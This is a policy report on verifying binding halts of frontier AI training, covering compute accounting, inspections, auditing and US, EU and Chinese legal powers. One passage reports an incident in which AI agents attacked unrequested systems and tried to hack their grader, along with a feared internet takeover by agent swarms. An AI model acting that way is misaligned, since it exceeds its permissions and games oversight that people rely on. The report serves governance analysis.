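# National regulators and international inspectors as verifiers of AI training halts

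## What a training halt is and who could check it

A training halt is a binding stop to the training of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. It may apply to one developer or to every developer in the world. Companies and countries that stop training lose ground to rivals that continue, so everyone affected by a halt wants to know whether the others are complying. Verification means gathering and judging evidence about compliance.

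A national regulator or an international inspectorate could check a training halt. A national regulator checks companies under one state's law and answers to that state. States set up an international inspectorate by agreement, and its staff check compliance inside the member states. As of early December 2026, no worldwide halt is in force and no inspectorate for AI training exists. Both are under discussion because the heads of the leading AI companies spent the autumn arguing in public about how fast their own work should go.

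### What stops and what carries on

An AI model is a large set of stored numbers that determine how a computer turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Training is the process that sets those numbers. The computer runs examples or practice tasks through the model, scores the result, and adjusts the numbers slightly so that the next result scores better. It repeats this for weeks or months. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as when a chatbot answers a question. During inference, the numbers stay fixed and the computer only calculates outputs.

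Both kinds of work run on accelerators, specialised chips that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is a hundred septillion additions and multiplications, according to Poleg's *The 50 Words That Explain AI*. The largest runs probably passed that size in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*.

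As a rough calculation, suppose one accelerator sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. It would need about 8,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, while 100,000 of them would need about 29 days. A run of this size is therefore very hard to hide in a small facility, but a developer that already owns the chips could complete one between two quarterly inspections.

Inference makes a training halt harder to verify, because the halt would normally allow it to continue. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which studies how a ban on certain research might be checked, assumes that companies would stop frontier research but could go on serving their existing models. Their data centres would therefore stay busy, and a satellite can detect the heat from a working data centre but not what the chips are calculating. Training and inference also overlap. In one common form of training,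 the model attempts a task many times, which is inference, and the computer then adjusts the model towards the attempts that succeeded.

Not every halt would ban all training. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) prohibits large-scale training but allows medium-scale runs, with inspectors confirming that developers use only approved methods. It also restricts research, because better algorithms can make models more capable without a large run. A limit in FLOP is attractive because operations can be counted, but it restricts only one input to a model's capability, and the same number of operations produces a stronger model each year.

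A halt also needs a starting point, which could be a capability threshold. This is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which the developer has to stop. The threshold might be a model that can do AI research without human help, or one that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. Testers examine each new model, and if it reaches the threshold, the obligation begins. People in the field call this an "if-then" commitment. A statement carried by AAP lists these commitments among the practical ways of reducing severe failures, but also says that risk management frameworks are immature and have few quantitative benchmarks. A developer could therefore dispute the test result that triggered the halt. Whether the developer complied would be a separate dispute, because testing one model reveals little about whether the company has since started training another.

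### One developer, or all of them

The rest of this report uses an imaginary case. A US company has 100,000 accelerators in its own data centres and rents more from cloud providers, some of them abroad. Its newest model crosses a threshold for automated AI research. In the first version, the US government orders only this company to stop training, and its competitors carry on. In the second, the United States, China and every other state with a frontier developer agree that all such developers must stop.

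If the order binds only the one company, a single legal system can reach nearly everything a verifier needs. The regulator can demand the company's records and question its staff, and lying to the regulator can be a crime. The people who need convincing are mostly American: officials, competitors who suspect that the halted developer is secretly catching up, and the public. The chips rented abroad are harder to verify because the regulator has weaker powers outside the country.

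Under a worldwide halt, the same company must also satisfy the Chinese government, which cannot subpoena it. Unless the agreement provides for more, China receives only a statement from the US government that US companies have stopped, and the US receives a similar statement about Chinese companies. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that restraint is rational only where each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained, but thinks a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. That is plausible, but someone would still have to monitor the warning signs, and the other side would have to believe their findings.

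A training halt, as the term is used here, binds a developer whether or not it still agrees. In November 2026 Anthropic, one of the leading US developers, put off training its next model, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the delay was six weeks and pushed the model to January. This was not a training halt, because the company chose the delay and could have ended it at will.

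### Finding a breach and punishing one

Verification produces a finding that the developer kept the halt, that it broke the halt, or that the evidence is inconclusive. Enforcement is what governments do about a breach. The draft treaty of 2025 separates the two. Its methods for detecting secret violations do not prevent open ones, such as a state announcing that it is resuming training. The treaty's first response to open violations is diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. A halt can equally have severe penalties but nobody in a position to find out that a training run has taken place.

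The two tasks still depend on each other, because a party tempted to cheat weighs the chance of being caught in time for others to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading and a following country as a game with costly monitoring and secret advances. Cooperation holds in the model as long as each country's gain from the pause at least covers the cost of enough monitoring to deter cheating. However, stocks of computing power keep growing during a pause, so a secret project needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier, and the others have less time to react. In one worked example, cooperation is sustainable until month 18.9. The exact figure depends on the example's assumptions, but the broader result depends little on them. Checks that were adequate when the halt began can become too slow even if inspectors keep doing the same work.

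A national regulator can often both find a breach and punish it, because it has legal power over the company, speaks its language, and can easily return for another inspection. But it belongs to a state with an interest in the result, so foreign governments may suspect that it would ignore a breach or that its superiors would suppress the finding.

An international inspectorate, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear material in member states, has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It has some authority with rival governments because it answers to all of them. But it enters only where states let it, sees only what the agreement allows, and usually has to leave any punishment to its members. The 2025 draft names two sources of danger that are hard for such a body to deal with: countries outside the agreement, and secret state-backed projects in countries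 within it. Inspectors have no right to enter countries outside the agreement. They at least have a mandate to investigate a secret state project in a member country, whereas a national regulator would be investigating its own government.

Companies might also check themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Anthropic was calling for a slowdown while leading the commercial race and preparing to go public. Even someone who thinks the company is sincere could want an outside party to provide the evidence that it had halted training.

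### Why the question is live in late 2026

In July 2026 employees of the frontier companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which has 1,386 signatories. They warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that each company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing frontier AI development, which they said do not yet exist. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence, commented that such an effort works only if it is international, and that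 a bad implementation could make things worse.

"Pacing" is a looser idea than halting. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses the term to mean moderating when developers build AIs above a specified capability level, within the United States or internationally. The group earlier published a scenario in which international coordination comes before serious domestic regulation, but it now suggests that starting domestically may be good in practice.

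Amodei took up the employees' phrase on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked machines.

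The essay proposes a plan in three steps, which need not follow strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
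3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

None of this is a training halt, and Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm it. Even the global step consists mostly of lesser measures. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the levels of agreement he had in mind. A ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Shared testing of models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still.

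*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that other company heads answered within hours. Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier and said that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Berkowitz also quotes the limit Amodei placed on the plan, which is that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by seven months on average since 2023. By this reasoning, a halt on US developers alone could last some months before the country lost its lead. A longer halt would need China's participation and some means of confirming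 it.

President Trump told reporters on 13 September that the warnings were exaggerated and that "whoever wins AI, wins", as NPR reported in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium, arguing that China would overtake the United States. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the companies to slow down if they wished and to stop pretending that they needed permission. A day later Trump said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). The White House has since backed embedded evaluators in a voluntary accord with the industry and moved to set up an incident hotline with China, but it has not endorsed a halt. The September remarks also matter for verification, because a Chinese official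 told by a US regulator that American training had stopped would remember that Trump had described AI as a race to be won.

Amodei's position on a full stop has depended on this same difficulty. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in late November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. On 6 December he wrote that neither Anthropic nor the United States should pause alone, but that they should join a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China", as International Business Times reported in *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). He thought the chances were very low, especially of sustaining such a pause, but that it was worth trying. The two statements conflict less than they appear to, because the fear that China would get there first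 is much weaker if China has stopped too and a verifier Washington trusts can confirm it.

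## Breaking a halt into claims that can be checked

A verifier must first break a halt into claims about things that can be inspected, such as buildings, chips, logs of the work chips did, and what employees remember, because the statement "training has stopped" can't be inspected directly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) offers a way to do this for AI rules in general, including halts. It takes a framework used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for nuclear material and adapts it to computing power. The paper focuses on computing power because accelerators are bulky and have few uses outside AI, whereas electricity has many other uses, and data and algorithms take up almost no space.

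### Four claims about computing power

The process starts with a declaration, a formal statement in which companies list their large groups of accelerators and what each group is doing. Baker and colleagues then give the verifier four subgoals, each of which is a claim to confirm. For the US company with 100,000 accelerators, the claims would be these:

1. The declared uses are accurate. If the company reports that a group of chips spent March answering customers' questions, the chips really did that.
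2. The declared uses have the required properties. A company can describe its work honestly and still be in breach, for instance by openly reporting a "routine update" that makes a model more capable and hoping that nobody objects.
3. The known data centres have no unexplained use. The company's reports on 90,000 chips could all be true while the other 10,000, in the same buildings, train a new model.
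4. No hidden data centres exist that are large enough to matter.

If all four claims are true, the company cannot have used large-scale computing power to break the rules. "Large-scale" means the work that thousands of high-end chips can do over several months, so the scheme does not cover smaller breaches.

A cheat has to defeat only one of the checks and will pick the easiest. Suppose a verifier would catch a false report nine times in ten but a hidden data centre only three times in ten. A company or state that wanted to cheat would build the hidden data centre, and its chance of being caught would be three in ten however good the other checks were. Baker and colleagues judge whole verification schemes by this weakest-link principle. The exception is that a cheat could spread one training run over several places and keep each part too small to notice. To address this, Baker and colleagues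 propose a lower threshold for each claim than for the overall rule being verified.

The required properties depend on the wording of the halt. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) distinguish restrictions on training, inference and post-training (further training that adjusts an existing model). An order that covers only new models would let the company keep improving its old ones. They also point out that once a dangerous model exists, the rules have to focus on its use. This applies to the US company, whose newest model can already do AI research. If the order didn't restrict inference, the company could use that model to design its successor during the halt.

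### Correctness, completeness and the problem of absence

A verifier tests a company's declaration for correctness by confirming that the declared chips did the declared work, and for completeness by looking for work or sites the company left out. Nuclear inspectors use the same terms. According to IAEA training slides, correctness gives assurance that a state has not diverted declared nuclear material, and completeness that it has no undeclared material.

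It is much harder to establish that a declaration is complete than that it is correct. The IAEA acknowledges that its system had limited ability to check completeness until the early 1990s, and that the discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq made change imperative. In 1995 the agency's board reaffirmed that inspections should cover both correctness and completeness, according to a timeline by the US Department of Energy (2021). Even now the agency often cannot confirm both. For 2024 it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states, as reported in NEI Magazine's *safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For 61 others it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had any undeclared material. It reached the same limited conclusion for 31 states without an additional protocol in force, the agreement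 that gives inspectors wider access. Similarly, an inspector who finds every declared AI accelerator switched off has not established whether undeclared ones are running.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains that a state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but has no comparable way to prove that no team on its territory is training a model. Even if the state can point to its laws and prosecutions, it will have great difficulty showing that it is not secretly violating those laws itself.

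Verifiers have three ways to approach the claim that no training is taking place. They start with declared sites, objects and people, because these are limited in number and the claims about them are concrete. They look for omissions and contradictions in the declarations. They also use any training input whose total is known. If the manufacturers' sales records show that a company has 100,000 accelerators, and inspectors can explain what all of them are doing, none of those are left over for a secret run. Inspectors can then check the claim by counting accelerators, but this works only if the total is complete, and chips from a secret factory would be missing from it.

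Harack and colleagues ask how worried a verifier should be about a perfect system that covers only 80% of a state's computing hardware, and answer that it depends on the agreement's purpose. For a training halt, the uncovered 20% would be worrying. If the system missed 20,000 of the company's 100,000 accelerators, those chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 145 days, assuming as before that each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

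### The six tasks of a verifier

The four claims cover large-scale computing. They leave out research that needs few chips, and they stop short of deciding who is to blame when something is wrong. With these added, verifying a halt involves six tasks:

1. List the developer's sites and chips.
2. Confirm that training has stopped there.
3. Confirm what the remaining computing is for.
4. Confirm that restricted research has stopped.
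5. Look for undeclared activity.
6. Establish a breach.

The list of sites and chips has to come early, because nobody can account for a chip they do not know about. After that, much of the work can go on in parallel. The US company's own buildings are easy to list, but the chips it rents belong to cloud providers, so the verifier needs the provider's record of what it owns as well as the developer's record of what it uses. Barnett and colleagues, who rate the technological readiness of different measures, see no technological obstacle to tracking shipments through manufacturers or to inspecting data centres periodically. They rate the readiness of chips that report their own location as low, which means that even working prototypes do not exist.

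An inspector has to confirm separately that training has stopped and what the remaining computing is for. Suppose a company switches off 60,000 accelerators and uses another 40,000 to serve customers. The inspector can see that the 60,000 have no power, but also has to establish that the 40,000 are running only the old models. One way to do this is compute accounting, which matches the accelerator hours available with the recorded uses.

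The search for undeclared activity is open-ended, but physical limits narrow it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests watching power grids and off-grid generators, since 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators draw about 130 megawatts. It also notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce at least that much electricity, so a state might be able to power a secret site without the grid.

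Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, asked whether someone could hide a training run on 100,000 H100s on the seabed. They found that power and cooling were manageable, but repairs were the main difficulty because large runs often break down. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when training Llama 3 on 16,384 accelerators, and technicians often have to fix such faults by hand. Teague and colleagues concluded that only a well-resourced state could run such a site, at great cost, and that sites underground or disguised as ordinary industry on land were more likely. A search with a limited budget should probably start with those land sites.

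The last task, establishing a breach, starts when the evidence is inconsistent. If chips that the US company rents in another country show unexplained use, the company, the cloud provider or the host government could be responsible. Baker and colleagues suggest a duty for providers and governments to report violations. A provider or government would normally notice a violation on its own premises or territory before a foreign verifier did, so its silence would indicate complicity. That is a reasonable presumption, but silence can also come from incompetence, so a verifier would want more evidence before accusing a government.

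### Research that needs only a few chips

Because better algorithms can make up for smaller training runs, a halt may also restrict research, as the 2025 draft treaty does. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, leaves it to negotiators to decide which research to restrict and concentrates on how to check the ban.

The difficulty is that algorithmic research can use very little compute. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half required fewer than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. That is a hundred-thousandth of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, and eight H100s could do it in about four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size in the world. At the US company, eight chips out of 100,000 would be too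 few to show up in any rounded accounts.

Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large model, so researchers need bigger tests, which are easier for a verifier to detect, to learn which ideas are useful. The verifier could also interview many of the people able to advance the frontier, since there are plausibly only thousands or tens of thousands of them. Scher guesses that criminalizing the research would cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

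Verifiers benefit from having few people to watch, but that advantage is disappearing as AI systems take over research. Once a model can do the research, a secret project needs chips and a copy of the model, but hardly any experts who might reveal it. The US company's model can already do this research, so confirming that research has stopped there would require checking the tasks given to the model as well as the work of the staff.

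Scher lists 28 possible measures in four groups: finding covert projects, monitoring declared organisations, checking the use of declared chips, and keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Whistleblowers and intelligence work look most useful against covert projects. For a known company, the best candidates are automated, such as an AI system that reads all the company's code and reports only possible violations, keeping its other secrets private. Outsiders would still have to make sure the system saw all the code and nobody had tricked it. A cheaper measure is to have at least five employees from different divisions sign a statement that no restricted research is under way. Scher thinks this would fail against a highly competent adversary.

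Inspectors could look for signs of secret research by reviewing the code of any permitted training on large clusters for methods that nobody had published before the halt. Someone who found a better algorithm in secret would probably want to use it on a large cluster, and most large clusters would be under inspection. Such reviews would make secret research less useful during the halt, but they would not prevent a researcher from saving up ideas until it ends or using them in a data centre that inspectors have not found. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

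### Five tests of a credible verifier

Whether anyone should rely on a finding depends on the verifier's access, technical skill, independence from the company, and independence from the company's state, and on whether the people who need convincing believe the verifier.

What auditors can detect depends heavily on their access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe four levels of audit for checking AI companies' safety and security. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks mostly testing one system from outside. At the second, they spend months reading internal documents and interviewing staff. Neither level could detect an undisclosed training run. At the third, with several years of access to all the company's systems and adequate compute accounting, auditors could find a major hidden run unless someone had compromised the monitoring equipment.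 The highest level, called "treaty-grade", is meant to expose even fairly small hidden runs by a rich and determined cheat. It would involve unannounced inspections and taking sample chips apart to look for tampering. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged this level infeasible, but thought it might be ready in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

Auditors who are both skilled and independent are hard to find, because few people understand frontier AI well enough to audit it, and many of them own shares in the companies that build it. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members take part if they disclosed theirs. They also warn against letting companies choose their auditors, which has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. Even an auditor whose fee does not depend on the result may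 favor the company in the hope of another contract.

A government inspector on a public salary avoids most of this, but is less independent of the state. That matters little when the US government halts one US company for its own reasons, because the government itself wants to know the truth. In a worldwide halt, China has to rely on the finding too, so the inspector's independence matters a great deal.

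A finding can be accurate without being believed, so belief is a separate test. Harack and colleagues distinguish direct verification, in which a foreign state or international body examines the activities itself, from indirect verification, in which it relies on an intermediary such as a domestic regulator. The state doing the checking will tend to prefer direct verification because it gives more reliable information, while the state under inspection will tend to prefer indirect verification because it protects that state's secrets. Brundage and colleagues observe that when the stakes are very high, even several years of full access would not satisfy someone who expects a company to exploit every opportunity to deceive. Rival governments may well view each other's companies this way.

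### Three kinds of violator

Who can verify a halt also depends on who is breaking it. The US company might deceive its government, the government might deliberately ignore the violation, or the government might be running the secret project itself.

Suppose first that the company tells the US government it has stopped training but continues at night on 10,000 of its accelerators. This deceives the US government and, under a worldwide halt, China as well, so both have good reason to uncover it. A national regulator with enough access and skill is well placed to do so. The company also has to keep many people quiet. Baker and colleagues list those who would know about undeclared use of a known data centre, including the researchers doing the work, the managers who ordered it and the staff who run the machines.

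Suppose a US official notices the night-time load and decides not to ask about it. This requires no order or forged document. The regulator still has access, skill and independence from the company, but it fails the test of independence from the state, so Beijing can't rely on its clean report. The evidence is still in the company's logs, where an outsider with the right to read them could find it. For this reason, Scher suggests that search warrants might need the backing of an international body to avoid "lax self-policing". An international judge appointed with the host country's consent could approve them.

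If the US government wanted to break the halt, it could copy the company's model to a military site and train it there on chips that appear on no list. The company's data centres would still pass every inspection, whether by Americans or foreigners, because they would be complying with the halt. The domestic regulator might not know about the site, or might lack the authority to enter it. Foreign governments would have to rely on their own intelligence, discrepancies in chip and power supplies, and insiders. A hidden data centre creates more potential witnesses than misuse of a known one, since builders, guards, chip suppliers and procurement staff would all learn something about it. But they would be informing on their own state, which can threaten them in ways that a company cannot.

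At the start of an investigation, a verifier may not know which of these it is facing. A gap of 10,000 accelerators in the US company's accounts could mean that the company is dishonest, that an official chose not to ask, or that the government has quietly moved the chips elsewhere. Asking the US regulator to investigate is sensible in the first case and useless in the second, and in the third it alerts the government that moved the chips.

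## The legal powers a national regulator can use

No US agency has the job of checking whether AI companies are training models, so a US regulator would have to use powers that Congress created for other purposes. The European Union has powers designed for AI, but they mostly concern models on the market. China's government has great power over Chinese companies, though little of it comes from its AI rules.

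### Demanding documents

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can send a company a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that can require documents, written answers and testimony. The FTC sent such demands to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Each was more than 50 pages long and asked about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was looking for possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

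The FTC can open an investigation without evidence of wrongdoing. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate simply to assure itself that a company is obeying the law. The agency's demand for information must be specific, relevant and within its authority. The last requirement is hard to meet for a training halt, because the FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices. If the US company with 100,000 accelerators told its customers that it had stopped training, the FTC could demand its computing logs to check. If the company had told the public nothing, it could argue that its training was outside the FTC's authority. The FTC would then have to ask a court to enforce the demand, and the company could finish a large run in about a month.

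Some state laws require AI developers to file reports without being asked. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, usually every three months. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk, as published by CounselStack, covers a model's development as well as its deployment. But developers don't have to declare their training runs or their chips. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to be closer to SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

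The EU's AI Act comes closer to what a verifier needs. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand technical documentation from companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. For the most capable models, that documentation includes the computing power and time used in training. Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, and under the Commission's 2025 guidelines they should estimate training compute before a large run starts. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

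China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require companies that offer AI services to the public to cooperate with inspections, explain their training data and algorithms, and give officials technical help.

The United States briefly had a reporting rule specifically for AI training. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to declare to the government any training run above 10²⁶ operations and any computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the peak output of 100,000 H100 accelerators. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent version with quarterly reports but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, as CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported.

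### Compelling testimony

Logs can be incomplete or forged, so a regulator also wants to question the people who ran the machines. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The engineers who schedule work on the accelerators would probably be more useful witnesses for checking a halt, and the FTC can call them too.

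Under US law, a company cannot withhold records on the grounds that they incriminate it, but its employees can refuse to answer questions that could lead to their own prosecution. The government can override a refusal by promising not to use the answers against the employee. If breaching a halt were a crime, regulators would probably have to make that promise to junior staff to learn who gave the instructions.

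SB 53 and the RAISE Act create no special procedure for questioning staff, although California's attorney general can subpoena witnesses under general powers. Articles 91 to 93 of the EU AI Act let the Commission require information from a company, but not sworn testimony from its engineers.

### Entering premises

The main US precedent on inspections is *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). In 1975, the owner of a plumbing and electrical business in Idaho refused to let in a workplace safety inspector who had no warrant. The Supreme Court ruled that the inspector needed one, but it made inspection warrants fairly easy to get. The government can either offer specific evidence of a violation or show that it chose the site under a neutral inspection plan. A judge can issue the warrant without telling the company, so the visit can still be a surprise.

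A plan to visit every data centre above a certain size once a quarter would probably meet this standard. However, an agency can use an inspection warrant only for inspections that Congress has authorised, and Congress has not authorised any agency to inspect data centres for AI training. A workplace safety inspector could enter the company's buildings to check the wiring but would have no authority to read the logs. The FBI could get an ordinary criminal warrant if it had good reason to suspect a crime, such as lying to a federal agency.

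As an exception, officials can inspect businesses in closely regulated industries without a warrant if the government has a substantial interest, requiring a warrant would make the inspections ineffective, and the law limits when and how inspectors may use the power. The Supreme Court set out this test in *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a junkyard. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it counted only four such industries: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running automobile junkyards. It declined to add hotels. Congress could try to add frontier AI, but a company would argue that warrantless inspections are unnecessary if inspectors can get a warrant without alerting it. It would be safer for the law to require warrants and keep a judge on call, since getting a warrant would then take hours rather than weeks.

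Articles 91 to 93 of the EU AI Act do not give the Commission the right to enter a developer's premises. Chinese police, by contrast, can enter internet companies' offices and machine rooms, question managers and copy records under rules from 2018. In July 2021, staff from seven government departments, including the Ministry of State Security, moved into the ride-hailing company Didi for a cybersecurity review.

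### Ordering an audit

A regulator without enough specialists can make the company pay for an outside examination. The FTC usually gets this power only after a case ends in a settlement or order. Its 2019 order against Facebook, for instance, required an independent assessor to review the company's privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Waiting for a case to end would be too late for a halt, because examiners have to start work in the first week. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires an outside audit.

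Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can use this power when documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, but that access would not show whether the company was training another model.

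In the United States, the current federal arrangement is voluntary. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord in September 2026. The accord originally had no deadlines, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies agreed on some in early December. By 31 December 2026, each is to form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The companies have not agreed on a date for the auditors to finish. None of these commitments commits a company to stop training, and missing a deadline would not in itself break the law. If a company falsely told the public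 that it had met a deadline, the FTC might be able to treat that as deception.

An earlier federal arrangement was even harder for outsiders to judge. An executive order of 2 June led to a voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier systems. The administration had not published the framework by September, when a group of advocates asked for its release in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). A foreign government could hardly rely on these reviews without seeing the rules.

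The main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would require annual audits of developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenue above $50 million. Developers with at least $10 billion of such spending and revenue above $5 billion would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. According to the sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), this organisation could see unredacted records at any time. It would judge whether the company manages catastrophic risk well enough, so Congress would have to add the task of checking that the company was keeping to a halt.

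The government needs staff who can understand audit results, whoever does the auditing. The think tank IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. The center works with companies by agreement and has no subpoena power of its own.

### Ordering the halt

No US or EU law now in force clearly lets an official order a company to stop training frontier models, though some existing powers come close.

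California law can in effect hold a developer to a halt it has promised. SB 53 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the US company's framework promised to stop training once a model could automate AI research, breaking that promise would violate state law. But the state can't require the company to make that promise, and the company can change its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act also relies on frameworks that companies write. The legislature originally passed a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed it, and the ban covered only release, not training.

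Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can also require measures to reduce a serious risk that an Article 92 evaluation has found. The Commission might argue that stopping further training is such a measure. The developer would point to Article 2, which excludes research and development on a model before it reaches the market. The Commission's argument might succeed for updates to an existing model, but it looks weak for a new one.

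China's 2023 measures let the authorities suspend a company's public AI service but do not cover research and development that has not led to a public service. The government could still stop a training run through its wider powers over data, networks and company managers. In November 2020, regulators summoned the executives of the payments company Ant Group, and its record share offering was suspended the next day. An order to stop training would be easy to give because a Chinese developer would be unlikely to question its legal basis, but foreigners may have no published decision or court record showing what the order covers.

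In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export law to restrict two frontier models, telling Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

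Lawfare identifies export rules as the likely mechanism. These rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The department can immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company through an "is informed" letter, without public comment. Just Security says the department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Lawfare considers the legal basis at least plausible on its face, but an essay in the Harvard Law Review questions whether the rules cover access to a model, because the outputs a user might obtain do not exist yet.

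Even if the letter was lawful, it restricted who could have the models and did not stop Anthropic from training new ones. It might have slowed training by excluding foreign staff, but a company with enough American engineers could have continued.

### Two proposals for blocking a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in certain kinds of incident. These include the model helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and evading its developer's control.

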